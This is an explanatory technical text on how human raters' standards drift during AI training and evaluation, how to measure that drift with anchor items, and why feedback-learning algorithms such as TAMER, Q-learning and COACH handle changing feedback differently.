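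A team can't assume that its raters will become stricter as its model improves. If supervisors regularly tell raters whether their verdicts match an answer key, the raters may become more lenient towards borderline answers instead. An automated judge's verdicts may also shift differently from people's. Albrecht and Spektor trained a simple neural network on a changing mix of examples, and it favoured the category that had become common.

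If raters' standards depend on the mix of good and bad answers, their verdicts should change most on borderline answers and stay the same on very good and very bad ones. The change should also reverse when bad answers become common again. To test this, researchers can give raters a batch with the old share of bad answers and see whether their old verdicts return. The batch has to be long enough for raters to adjust, because the people who judged skin lesions carried standards from one block of pictures into the next.

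### Criteria that form during grading

Raters may also begin without a settled standard and work one out as they go. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, call this criteria drift. In their study, nine people who built products with language models used EvalGen. This tool writes automatic checks for a model's outputs and selects the checks that best match the user's own grades. GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out and describe up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets. Participants marked a sample of the outputs good or bad while thinking aloud.

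Five of the nine participants added criteria when they came across a kind of bad output they hadn't thought of, and reinterpreted old ones to fit what the model usually did. At first, two participants failed any output in which the model had extracted something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant noticed that the model sometimes wrote "#Nike" and sometimes "Nike", became unsure what the rule against hashtags was supposed to exclude, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

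The proper-noun rule became more lenient, so people do not always become stricter as they gain experience with a model. One participant twice gave an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, even though they did not think it was bad. Grades can therefore stay consistent even after the grader's opinion has changed.

The study was small, and each person had at most 40 minutes with the tool, so it can't show whether criteria stop changing after a few days of work. It does suggest that if raters are still working out their criteria, their verdicts should change for answers that share some feature, such as hashtags, and they should be able to state the rule they now apply. The changes should cluster at the start of a project and whenever the model begins to do something new. To test this, a team can ask raters to write down their current rules and grade their first answers again.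 If the new grades are consistent with their later grades, the early ones came from criteria the raters were still working out, and the team can replace them. The team can also have raters practise before their grades count. One of Shankar's participants wanted the tool to make everyone look at 20 examples first.

### Changed values and unsteady answers

Someone who judges the same case differently on two days may have changed their mind, or may find the case so close that they could give either answer. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tried to separate these explanations using a question that people were likely to take seriously. They asked which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

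Participants compared 60 pairs in each of up to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' sides to make the repeats harder to recognise. The results cover only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. People who return for a third session may be steadier than those who drop out.

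On average, people gave a different answer from their usual one 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less so when the features were more evenly divided. Reversals in a tenth of raters' verdicts therefore don't by themselves show that the raters' values have changed.

Showing someone the same pair twice in one session measures how unsteady their choices are, since few people change their values within an hour. If they see the pair again days later, a reversal could also come from a real change in values. Comparing the two reversal rates would separate unsteadiness from real change, but the stability score that Keswani and colleagues used combines both kinds of repeat. They looked for changed values separately, by fitting a statistical model to each person's 60 choices in a session and measuring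 how often the models from two sessions agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12).

They then divided people at the median on both measures:

| | Models agree across sessions | Models differ across sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Steady answers to repeated pairs | 147 people | 49 people |
| Unsteady answers to repeated pairs | 55 people | 153 people |

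A split at the median puts about half of the people in the unsteady group however steady everyone is, so the table can't show how common changed values are. A difference between two fitted models is also weak evidence that someone's values changed. With eight features and only 60 choices, someone who answers erratically will produce a different model each time without having changed their mind. The two measures had a correlation of 0.65, as one would expect if erratic answers affected both. For the 153 people who were unsteady on both, the measured total shift in feature weights tended to rise with each session (a correlation of 0.74). That total adds up the changes between sessions and can never fall, so it would rise even if the answers were pure noise.

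The predictive models provide better evidence. Keswani and colleagues trained a model on a person's choices from one session and tested it on later sessions. For the same 153 people, errors increased with the number of choices made since training in three of four tests, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. Steady noise would make predictions poor from the start but would not make them worse over time. The increase suggests that some people's values changed, unless their answers became noisier during the study. The unsteady group's overall error rate was also higher than the steady group's, by 16 percentage points when each person had their own model and by 5 points when a version of GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on everyone's choices.

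Over the sessions, the people with steady answers came to base their choices on fewer features. They may have been tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right and that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

If someone's values have changed, they should make the same new judgment when retested after rest, apply it in clear cases as well as close ones, and give a reason for it. For example, a participant who has decided that past drinking should not count against a patient should ignore it in every pair of patients they compare.

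### Fatigue and rater drift

Researchers have long checked whether people who score large numbers of exam essays keep to a fixed standard. In *Monitoring Rater Performance Over Time*, Myford and Wolfe (2009) analysed scores from the 2002 Advanced Placement exam in English literature, which American secondary school students take for university credit. Some raters became significantly more or less accurate over the scoring period. Others changed how they used the categories on the scale, as when a rater stops giving the top and bottom marks. Such changes, known as rater drift, need not affect the average score, so a team that watches only the average can miss them.

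This evidence shows that experienced raters change, but not that tiredness is the reason. Practice or forgetting the training can also change how someone scores. Fatigue is easier to recognise by when scores change than by whether they rise or fall. Its effects should build up within a session and lessen after a break, whereas a rater who has adopted a new criterion will still be using it the next morning. Tired raters should also be more likely to score the same item differently on a second look, and they may answer faster and consider less of the material they are rating.

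To use the timing of a change in feedback to find its cause, a team has to present answers in random order. If the difficult requests always come last, raters will seem to get tired even when they don't. With a random order, the team can compare ratings from the first and last hours of a day, and ratings from the last hour of one day and the first hour of the next.

### How to use anchor items

These signs don't help much if the agent has changed at the same time, because the raters are then judging different behaviour. Anchor items solve this problem. They are fixed examples that people score again at intervals, so any change in their scores must come from the judging. Wolfe, Myford and colleagues (2007) applied the same idea to exam marking in *Monitoring Reader Performance and DRIFT in the AP English Literature and Composition Examination*, where they examined whether drift is easier to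 detect when readers score a shared set of benchmark essays.

Zhang and Esposito's equation can be extended to explain why it works. Let α be the fixed quality of the anchors, and let severity γₜ now change over time:

- anchors in week 0: α + γ₀
- anchors in week 8: α + γ₈
- new model in week 8: θ₈ + γ₈

Subtracting the first line from the second leaves γ₈ − γ₀, the change in the raters. Subtracting the second from the third leaves θ₈ − α, the change in the model. This assumes that a rater's severity affects all answers equally.

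For a language model, an anchor is a saved request with the answer the model gave. For a robot it can be a video, but the video should include what the robot did beforehand, since the trainers of the virtual dog scored the same step differently depending on what came before it. A random sample of the old model's ordinary work is the best basis for comparing models. A team may want to add borderline answers, which are the most likely to reveal a change, but it should report them separately or they will make the drift look larger than it is in ordinary work. It should also leave out answers that can become wrong with time, such as the name of the current world chess champion, because a rater who marks down an outdated answer is applying the same standard as before.

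Raters should not be able to tell which model version wrote an answer, or they may score an old one more leniently. Removing the version's name may not be enough if the new model formats its answers differently. The anchors should also look like ordinary work and appear among it at random, because raters may judge an answer by comparison with the one before. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) presents a statistical model of scoring that measures this effect with a separate number, ρ, for each rater. If ρ is positive, the rater tends to be harsher after a good item. When anchors are placed at random, old and new answers follow equally good answers on average, so the comparison between them is fair.

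Supervisors should not tell raters how they did on the anchors. Lyu's experiments showed that correcting raters can reverse the direction of a shift, and a rater who has just heard the approved verdict will probably remember it.

The faster things change, the more often the anchors need repeating. In Zhang and Esposito's data, an evaluation of the interviewing agent lost much of its value after about five weeks. They call that estimate imprecise, and it describes changes in the agent rather than in the feedback. It is sensible to repeat the anchors at regular intervals, and also before and after any new guideline, model release or change of automated judge.

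Each round should include some of the original raters. Without them, the team couldn't tell a change in the raters' standards from a change in who the raters are. The team also needs to know how often raters reverse themselves for no lasting reason, which it can measure by having the same raters score some anchors again after a few days. The gap should be long enough for raters to forget individual answers but too short for their standards to move much.

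### A worked example

In this constructed example, a team saves 200 answers from its old model as anchors. The same raters approve 140 of them (70 percent) in week 0 and 116 (58 percent) in week 8.

If the two rounds had used separate samples of answers, the standard error of the difference would be:

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 200) = 0.048, or 4.8 percentage points

The drop of 12 points is about 2.5 standard errors, which would be fairly strong evidence of a change. But the rounds used the same answers, and the separate-samples formula throws that information away. Part of its standard error comes from the chance that one sample contains better answers than the other, which can't happen here. A paired test compares each answer with itself. It needs the individual verdicts:

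| | Approved in week 8 | Rejected in week 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in week 0 | 106 | 34 | 140 |
| Rejected in week 0 | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 116 | 84 | 200 |

Only the 44 answers whose verdict changed tell us about drift. If the raters had merely been inconsistent, with no overall trend, about 22 would have gone each way. Instead, 34 went from approved to rejected and 10 went the other way. McNemar's test, the standard paired test for yes-or-no data, divides the difference by the square root of the total:

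(34 − 10) / √44 = 3.6

With the paired data, the same drop is 3.6 standard errors instead of 2.5. Its standard error is 3.2 points, and its 95 percent interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. The separate-samples formula in effect assumes that the verdicts in week 8 were unrelated to those in week 0, in which case about 94 answers would have changed.

This calculation treats the answers as independent. If one rater scored a large share of them, that person's bad week could cause much of the drop, so the team should repeat the analysis for each rater.

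A retest shows how much of the change is inconsistency. Suppose the raters also scored all 200 anchors a few days after week 0, and 20 verdicts changed, 10 in each direction, so approval stayed at 70 percent. In week 8, the 10 changes from rejected to approved match the retest. But there are 24 more changes from approved to rejected than in the retest, which accounts for the whole 12-point drop in approval.

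Now suppose that the team has a new model and that raters approve 75 percent of its answers in week 8. The old model scores 58 percent by the week 8 standard, so the new model gains 17 points. Comparing the new model's 75 percent with the old model's 70 percent from week 0 would show a gain of only 5 points, because the standard was more lenient in week 0. If the new figure also comes from 200 answers, the 17-point gain has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Having both models answer the same requests would usually reduce that margin.

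The gain of 17 points applies to the week 8 standard. A stricter standard affects only the answers that fall between the old and new thresholds, and a better model may have fewer of those, so the team can't simply add the 12 points back and conclude that the week 0 raters would have approved 87 percent. If the team instead assumes that drift changed the log-odds of approval (the logarithm of the chance of approval divided by the chance of rejection) equally for both models, the estimate is 84 percent. The team can't tell from the anchors which estimate is closer to the truth.

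### From the drop to its cause

The anchors in the example show that the raters became stricter, but the average does not show why. To find out, the team can look at the same scores in more detail and run a few extra checks. The results below are also invented, and each would point to a different cause.

| Check in week 8 | Possible result | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare approval of anchors early and late in sessions | 68% in the first half, 48% in the second | Fatigue | Shorten sessions and distrust late scores |
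| Give raters a long batch with the old share of bad answers | Approval of anchors returns to about 70% | Judging by the recent mix | Compare old and new models in the same week |
| Look for features that newly rejected anchors share | Most of them state facts without a source | A new criterion | Write it into the guideline and re-grade early answers |
| Ask rested raters to reconsider and explain | They stand by the rejections and now care more about accuracy than tone | Changed values | Treat the new verdicts as the target |
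| Compare raters with one another | One rater's approval fell by 40 points and the others' held steady | A change in one person | Retrain that rater or adjust the scores |

Feedback can change for more than one reason at once. A tired rater may also have adopted a new criterion, in which case a break will reduce the drop in ratings but not eliminate it. Once the team knows how much of the drop each cause explains, it can decide how much weight to give the older feedback.

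The team can also compare the original raters with new ones. It trains several people with the guideline from week 0 and has them score the anchors without first working on the new model's answers. If they approve about 70 percent, the change probably came from the original raters' experience on the project. If they approve about 58 percent, the cause may lie outside the project. For example, people who use better models at home may arrive expecting more. But new raters differ in severity, as the two main reviewers of the interviewing agent did, so scores from one or two of them are weak evidence. New raters also lack practice, and their criteria may still be forming.

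### What anchors cannot show

The change in the raters' scores also doesn't show which standard is better. Raters in week 8 may be catching errors they missed in week 0, or they may have become too strict. The team can check a sample of the newly rejected answers against independent evidence, such as whether the code runs or the cited source exists, but many judgements of tone or helpfulness can't be checked this way.

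Anchors also become less reliable over time. Raters may recognise them after a few rounds and repeat their earlier verdicts, like the participant in Shankar's study who graded for consistency. If the model improves a lot, an old answer may look so clumsy that raters can tell it came from an earlier version. A team can link new anchors to old ones by having the same raters score both sets in the same week, before the old ones are retired. But each link adds error. If every link had a standard error of 3.2 points, as in the example, a chain of four independent links would have a standard error of 6.4 points, so it helps to keep some of the original anchors in use for as long as possible.

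The most serious gap is behaviour that no old item contains. Suppose the old model only answered questions, while the new one can also send emails. Raters may be impressed at first when it sends an email without asking, but consider this reckless a month later. The anchors include no emails, so their scores could stay at 70 percent while the raters' standard for this behaviour reversed. Shankar and colleagues found that people form new criteria when they meet new kinds of output, so standards are also most likely to be unsettled for new behaviour. To catch such a change, the team has to save examples as soon as the behaviour appears and have raters score them again later. The raters' first scores are only a starting point, because nobody can recover what they would have thought of the behaviour before they saw it.

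## What goes wrong in a learner that assumes fixed feedback

A learner that assumes fixed feedback treats every score as a measurement on the same scale. If the trainer's standard changes, old and new scores are no longer comparable, and the learner can abandon a good action just because the trainer now praises it less.

### How TAMER learns

TAMER, which Knox and Stone tested on Tetris in 2008, shows the problem in its simplest form. It tries to predict how the trainer would score each action. In Tetris, an action is a choice of where to put the falling piece, and the program describes it by how it would change features of the board, such as the number of holes or the height of the tallest column. Each feature has a weight, which starts at zero. On every move, the program goes through these steps:

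1. For each possible placement, multiply the change in each feature by that feature's weight and add up the results. The sum is the predicted feedback.
2. Choose the placement with the highest prediction, picking at random if there is a tie.
3. If the trainer responds, subtract the prediction from the feedback to get the error.
4. Change each weight by the step size × the error × the change in that feature.

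Suppose the first placement makes one new hole and raises the tallest column by two rows. All weights are zero, so the program predicts 0. The trainer gives −1, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.1, the weight for holes becomes −0.1 and the weight for height becomes −0.2. The program now predicts +0.2 for a placement that lowers the tallest column by one row, although the trainer has never scored such a placement.

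Most reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, but TAMER considers only the feedback for the next action. Knox and Stone assumed that trainers already take an action's later effects into account when they score it. If each action has its own estimate, with no shared features, the four steps reduce to one rule:

new estimate = old estimate + step size × (feedback − old estimate)

Nothing in the rule records when the trainer gave a score or how the agent was behaving at the time.

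### How praise can make the learner switch

The earlier example had three actions worth 0, 5 and 10 points and a trainer who reported the advantage. Early in training, the middle action earned +4.25 and the best action +9.25. Suppose the learner has stored these values as its estimates. Late in training, the trainer gives the middle action −4.25 and the best action +0.75. The table shows a learner with a step size of 0.2 while the trainer's feedback stays at these late values. The worst action has an estimate of −0.75, so the learner never chooses it.

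| Move | Action taken | Feedback | Estimate for best | Estimate for middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 9.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | Best | +0.75 | 7.55 | 4.25 |
| 2 | Best | +0.75 | 6.19 | 4.25 |
| 3 | Best | +0.75 | 5.10 | 4.25 |
| 4 | Best | +0.75 | 4.23 | 4.25 |
| 5 | Middle | −4.25 | 4.23 | 2.55 |
| 6–8 | Best | +0.75 each time | 2.53 | 2.55 |
| 9 | Middle | −4.25 | 2.53 | 1.19 |
| 10–16 | Best | +0.75 each time | 1.12 | 1.19 |
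| 17 | Middle | −4.25 | 1.12 | 0.10 |
| 18 onwards | Best | +0.75 each time | falls towards 0.75 | 0.10 |

The trainer praised the best action every time and never preferred the middle one, yet the learner lapsed three times because it compared a new score with an old one. The trainer had scored the middle action +4.25 when the agent averaged 0.75 points, and the best action +0.75 when it averaged 9.25. Adding each average back gives the correct values, 5 and 10, but a real learner doesn't know what average the trainer had in mind.

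Between the early and late stages, the trainer's scores for both actions fell by 8.5 points. If the learner had tried the two actions equally often, its estimates would have fallen together and stayed 5 points apart. But TAMER always takes the action with the highest prediction, so it lowered only its estimate for the best action until that estimate fell below the other one.

Three lapses that lose 5 points each do little harm in this task. A robot, however, may face hundreds of situations, each with several inferior actions that its trainer once praised, and it may have to unlearn them separately. Shared features could make this better or worse, because fainter praise for one action also changes the predictions for similar ones. The effect of a lapse also depends on how the trainer reacts. A trainer who reports the advantage would praise the next correct action more warmly, because the lapse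 lowers the agent's average.

### Why recency weighting is only a partial cure

Knox and Stone asked for models that give newer feedback more weight, and a constant step size does this. With a step size of 0.2, the newest score makes up 20 percent of an estimate, the one before it 16 percent, and the one before that 12.8 percent. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues describe TAMER as fitting all the feedback collected so far and weighting every score equally. If each action has its own estimate, that estimate is the plain average of the action's scores.

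The next table compares these methods on the same example. For the plain average, we assume the learner has ten early scores for each action.

| How the learner weights feedback | Late praises before the first lapse | Total lapses | Late praises before the last lapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 15 | 7 | 263 |
| Step size 0.2 | 4 | 3 | 14 |
| Step size 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A learner that forgets faster has its first lapse sooner but also recovers sooner. No constant step size prevents the first lapse, because repeated scores of +0.75 always pull the estimate below 4.25. Recency weighting can correct the old score for the middle action only after the agent takes that action again.

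A large step size also makes the learner sensitive to mistakes. At 0.5, one mistake by the trainer moves an estimate halfway to the wrong score. Knox and Stone suspected that their constant step size limited how well TAMER could play. TAMER cleared about 66 lines a game by the third game, far sooner than programs that learned without a trainer, but the best of those programs eventually cleared more than 500,000 lines a game. Their analysis was informal, and they thought the simple linear model might also have limited its play.

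Updating a model one score at a time doesn't necessarily give recent scores much more weight either. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) again recommended giving recent feedback more weight and relied on incremental updates to do it. In one experiment, they used a step size of 0.001 to fit models to feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. At that step size, if an action had its own estimate and received 100 scores, the first score would still count about 91 percent as much as the last.

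### A robot that moved when praised for staying

MacGlashan and colleagues produced this kind of failure on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. One of the researchers trained it with a game controller, and several quick presses added up to a larger reward. The robot was supposed to stay still when it saw a pink ball and move forward when it saw only a cylinder.

The trainer first taught the TAMER robot to stay by giving many rapid rewards while the ball was in view. The trainer then taught it to move forward when only the cylinder was in view. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it moved forward.

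For example, suppose that with both objects in view, TAMER predicted a reward of 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward. The trainer then gives a single reward of +1 for staying. The trainer means it as approval, but it is 4 points below the prediction. With a step size of 0.3, the update lowers the prediction for staying to 5 − 0.3 × 4 = 3.8, which is less than the 4 predicted for moving forward.

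MacGlashan and colleagues built this scenario to expose the flaw, so it doesn't show how often the flaw appears in ordinary training. The trainer kept the same standard but pressed the button fewer times, which changed the scale of the feedback without changing the ranking of the actions. A trainer who presses less often because they are tired or satisfied could cause the same error without knowing it.

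During the robot's ordinary training, TAMER also tended to lose old behaviour when it learned something new, and the trainer had to repeat the earlier feedback. In one task, the robot was meant to travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder. After the trainer taught it the cylinder half, it forgot part of the ball half and drifted off course. These are one trainer's observations, without counts or a statistical test. MacGlashan and colleagues did count failures in a simulated grid world, where some TAMER learners that received advantage feedback never improved.

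Someone training a robot can look for the same symptom. If the robot abandons a behaviour soon after mild praise, with no punishment in between, it is probably comparing new feedback with older, stronger feedback.

### Silence and weak praise

The TurtleBot's trainer might have done better to give no feedback. The 2008 version of TAMER doesn't learn when the trainer is silent, so in the invented example its prediction for staying would have remained at 5, and the robot would have stayed.

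Suppose the trainer in the three-action example stays silent late in training instead of giving the best action +0.75. A learner that ignores silence would keep its estimate at 9.25 and never lapse. A learner that counts silence as zero would lapse four times, one more time than with the weak praise.

MacGlashan and colleagues write that TAMER does not treat zero as special, which doesn't match the 2008 algorithm. They may mean a different version, since *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) notes that several exist. Anyone using TAMER should therefore check what their version does when no feedback arrives. Whether or not a version treats zero as special, a small positive score lowers any estimate above it.

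If a trainer uses silence to show disapproval, as a dog trainer does by no longer rewarding low jumps, a learner that ignores silence would keep its old high estimate for the low jump. It would still choose the high jump if that earned a larger reward than the low jump ever had. But if the trainer gave the same treat for each new success, the learner would have no reason to prefer the high jump.

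### What Q-learning's guarantee requires

Q-learning, the method that the simulated cook Sophie used, also counts the rewards an agent can expect later. After each action, it updates its estimate by the rule:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − α) Q(s,a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′,b)]

Here α is the step size, r the reward, s′ the next state and γ the discount factor. The last term is the highest estimate for any action b in the next state.

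*Q-Learning* (Watkins and Dayan, 1992) proved that these estimates reach the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. Individual rewards may vary within fixed limits, but the average reward and the probability of reaching each next state must depend only on the current state and the action. The learner must keep a separate estimate for each action in each state, and try every action in every state infinitely often. A trainer whose standards keep rising violates the condition on average reward.

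The step sizes for each action in each state must also add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum:

Σ αᵢ = ∞ and Σ αᵢ² < ∞

The first condition lets the learner recover from a starting estimate, however wrong. The second makes the effect of random errors in the rewards die away. The step sizes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. A constant step size of 0.2 fails the second, because every step adds another 0.04 to the sum of squares, so the estimates keep shifting with each noisy reward.

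The proof therefore requires a learner that becomes steadily harder to change. With steps of 1/n, the hundredth score moves an estimate only 1 percent of the way towards the new value. This works well if the trainer never changes, but to follow a drifting trainer, the learner needs a constant step size like the one Knox and Stone used.

The guarantee still holds if a trainer's standards change and then settle, because the proof works for any starting estimates, including those learned under the old standards. Recovery can be slow, though. In a one-step task, a learner that has averaged 1,000 scores under the old standard needs another 1,000 under the new one to move its estimate halfway. If a trainer judges the agent against the agent's own behaviour, the feedback may never settle, because it changes the behaviour, which in turn changes the feedback.

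### Old feedback in stored experience

Watkins and Dayan's proof describes the learner's past as a deck of cards, with one experience on each card and the newest on top. To reproduce an estimate, someone goes down the deck to the first card with the right state and action and accepts its reward with a probability equal to the step size. If they don't accept it, they throw the card away and look for the next match. If they reach the bottom, they use the starting estimate.

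The same picture explains the learner's first lapse. After four late scores at a step size of 0.2, the chance of passing all four cards and reaching the starting estimate is 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. The average result is 0.41 × 9.25 + 0.59 × 0.75 = 4.23, the estimate at which the learner switched to the middle action. Most of that estimate still comes from the old standard, even after four newer scores.

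Many later programs store their experiences and train on them repeatedly, so people don't have to give as much feedback. Watkins and Dayan compared this to putting used cards back into the deck, and noted that it biases the learner towards the rewards it happened to record. If rewards are fixed, the bias shrinks as the learner collects more of them. If the trainer's standard drifts, the recorded rewards become out of date, and each reuse trains the learner on the old standard again.

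A stored experience combines facts with the trainer's opinion. If a robot at a door turned left and reached the hall, that remains true, but the trainer's +1 for turning left records only what the trainer thought at the time. Zhang and colleagues describe Deep TAMER, a neural-network version of TAMER, as storing experiences this way.

Even a learner built for changing feedback can reuse old scores as if they were new. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, extended COACH, the algorithm based on the idea that trainers report the advantage. Their agent worked from the raw images of the video game Minecraft. It stored short stretches of experience, each ending with a piece of feedback, and trained on random samples of them. Because the stored actions came from older policies, the program multiplied each action's contribution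 to the update by a ratio:

probability of the action under the current policy / probability when the agent took it

This corrects for how often the agent now takes an action, but leaves the trainer's score unchanged. In the three-action example, the agent takes the middle action 5 percent of the time early in training and 80 percent of the time halfway through. The ratio is 0.80 / 0.05 = 16, so the program would give early praise for that action 16 times the weight, even though the trainer is now indifferent to it. Late in training, the agent again takes the middle action 5 percent of the time, so the ratio is 1 and the program would replay the early praise at full strength, even though the trainer now punishes the action.

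Arumugam's trainers could give only −1, 0 or +1, so the strength of their feedback could not drift much, but its sign could still become outdated. Even so, the agent learned its tasks in 10 to 15 minutes of training, so outdated feedback doesn't necessarily stop a learner from succeeding, at least in a session that short.

### Inconsistent feedback to an artificial arm

*Online Human Training of a Myoelectric Prosthesis Controller via Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (Pilarski, Dawson and colleagues, 2011) studies a controller that might have to keep learning for years. A myoelectric prosthesis is an artificial limb that responds to electrical signals from the wearer's muscles. These signals and the wearer's needs change, and most controllers need a specialist to readjust them. The researchers wanted wearers to do this themselves by expressing approval and disapproval.

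Researchers recorded muscle signals from one person without an amputation and used them to control the elbow and wrist of a simulated arm. A user watched the arm on a screen with the target position superimposed and pressed keys to give feedback of +0.5 or −0.5. After less than ten minutes of this training, the arm kept to its targets for most of a test that used signals recorded on a different day. Some positions were consistently a little too high or too low, which the researchers attributed mostly to the user's decisions about what was good enough.

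The controller has two parts. An actor chooses each joint's speed at random from a bell curve with mean μ and spread σ, while a critic predicts future reward. After each movement, the program calculates how much better or worse things went than predicted:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

It then uses δ to adjust the prediction, the mean and the spread. As the predictions improved during training, σ shrank and the arm moved more precisely.

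Pilarski and colleagues expected the same mechanism to help when a user's wishes changed. New feedback would make the predictions wrong, σ would grow, and the arm would try a wider range of movements until it found what the user now wanted. But they warned that feedback which stayed inconsistent for a long time could also make σ grow and spoil a good policy, since the controller can't distinguish a careless user from one who has changed their mind.

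Silence can also cause trouble, because this controller counts missing feedback as a reward of zero. Once the critic has learned to predict positive reward, that zero makes δ negative, so a satisfied user who stops pressing keys could disrupt the arm's good behaviour. The researchers suggested turning learning off after training as one remedy, but they would have preferred a way to keep the reward consistent when the user gives less feedback.

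The 2011 paper's discussion raises the possibility that the arm's policy got worse when feedback became inconsistent, which Zhang and colleagues later reported as a finding. Its two experiments show that people can train such a controller quickly, but neither compared consistent with inconsistent feedback, so they don't show how much inconsistency the controller can tolerate.

### When assuming fixed feedback does little harm

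If training is short, the agent may be good enough before the trainer's standards have moved far. The nine people who trained TAMER on Tetris in 2008 gave more feedback per game until the third game, when the agent reached roughly its peak. After that their feedback fell sharply, although the games stayed about as long. Most had stopped by the end of the fifth game because they thought they couldn't improve the agent further. Without new feedback, the agent's policy stayed the same, so it couldn't unlearn anything. TAMER also succeeded with the TurtleBot's three simpler behaviours, such as following the ball.

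Stable criteria also help a learner that assumes fixed feedback. If a trainer always gives +1 for a correct action and −1 for a wrong one, all the scores stay on the same scale and the learner can safely average them. Forgetting old feedback would then waste information. A trainer is more likely to keep to this rule when the task has a clear right answer, such as putting a part in the correct bin.

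A learner may keep choosing the right action even when the trainer's standards change, depending on the scores it has stored for actions it no longer takes. Ho's trainers gradually praised the virtual dog less for correct steps, but after 12 days they were still giving about +0.43. A TAMER learner would be safe if its trainer had always punished wrong steps, because its estimates for them would be negative. It would be at risk if its trainer had once given +0.8 to any step along the path, including steps in the wrong direction, because its estimates for those steps could still be above +0.43.

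Before relying on a learner that assumes fixed feedback, a team can compare the praise its trainers now give for the agent's usual action with the learner's stored estimate for the next-best action. If the current praise is lower, the learner will eventually switch to the next-best action. The team can prevent this by having the agent retry that action under supervision, so that the trainers can score both actions by the same standard.

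## Learning from feedback that is relative to current behaviour

If trainers judge an action against what the agent usually does, the learner can use their scores without converting them to a fixed scale. MacGlashan and colleagues based COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on this idea. COACH uses each piece of feedback to make recent actions more or less likely, then discards it. Unlike TAMER, it doesn't keep predicted scores that old praise could distort.

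### The trainer as critic

The controller for the artificial arm used its critic's prediction error, δ, to adjust its movements. If the critic's predictions are right, δ equals the action's advantage on average. MacGlashan and colleagues reasoned that if people already report the advantage, the trainer can replace the critic.

They also noted that behaviour analysis, the applied psychology of training, teaches trainers to vary praise and blame with the learner's progress, much as the advantage varies.

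COACH stores its policy as a set of adjustable numbers, θ. When the agent takes action a in state s and receives feedback f, the basic version changes them by:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here α is the step size, and the gradient ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that raises the action's probability fastest. Positive feedback moves θ in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Silence counts as zero feedback and leaves θ unchanged, so a satisfied trainer can stop responding without damaging the policy.

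Dividing by π(a|s) corrects for how often the agent takes each action. An action with probability 0.05 has far fewer chances to receive feedback than one with probability 0.90, so each of its scores must be weighted more heavily.

The guarantee comes from a 1999 result by Sutton's team, which gives the gradient of the agent's expected total reward:

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The weight d(s) reflects how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. If the trainer's feedback equals Q on average, COACH's average update follows this gradient. With suitable step sizes, the policy then converges to a local optimum, where no small change to the policy can improve it.

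### Why a shifted zero point does no harm

The feedback doesn't have to equal Q. Suppose the trainer subtracts some amount v(s), which can depend on the state but not on the action. On average, this changes the update in that state by minus the following amount:

Σₐ π(a|s) × v(s) × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s) = v(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s) = 0

The two π(a|s) terms cancel, and the remaining gradients add up to zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The agent's average result, V(s), doesn't depend on the action, so a trainer who reports the advantage, Q − V, causes the same average update as one who reports Q.

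The three-action example shows this in numbers. Suppose the agent uses a softmax policy, in which each action has a preference θ and a probability proportional to e^θ. The update formula then gives, for each action:

expected push on its preference = its probability × (its feedback − the average feedback)

Advantages average zero, so the push is simply the action's probability times its advantage.

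| Stage | Push on worst | Push on middle | Push on best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 × −0.75 = −0.675 | 0.05 × 4.25 = +0.2125 | 0.05 × 9.25 = +0.4625 |
| Halfway | 0.10 × −5 = −0.5 | 0.80 × 0 = 0 | 0.10 × 5 = +0.5 |
| Late | 0.05 × −9.25 = −0.4625 | 0.05 × −4.25 = −0.2125 | 0.90 × 0.75 = +0.675 |

COACH favours the best action at every stage, even though the trainer's praise for it shrinks from 9.25 to 0.75. The table would be the same if the trainer always scored the actions 0, 5 and 10. For example, the late push on the middle action would be 0.05 × (5 − 9.25) = −0.2125.

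However, the two trainers have the same effect only on average. Late in training, the fixed-scale trainer still gives the middle action 5 points, which raises the agent's preference for it each time. That preference falls overall only because the agent usually takes the best action, and each score of 10 for that action lowers the agent's preference for the others. The trainer who reports the advantage gives the middle action −4.25, which lowers the preference for it immediately.

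Under this update, the TurtleBot would not have moved off after mild praise for staying, because any positive score for staying makes staying more likely.

### Reaction time and earlier actions

People take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to respond, and a robot that makes 30 decisions a second makes about 6 to 24 more in that time. People also often mean to judge several actions at once. Real-time COACH handles this in two ways.

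First, it applies feedback to the situation from d decisions ago. Second, it keeps an eligibility trace, a running record of the gradients of recent actions. At each decision it multiplies the trace by λ, a number between 0 and 1, and adds the newest gradient. Feedback then changes θ in the direction of the whole trace, so an action n decisions further back gets λⁿ times as much credit.

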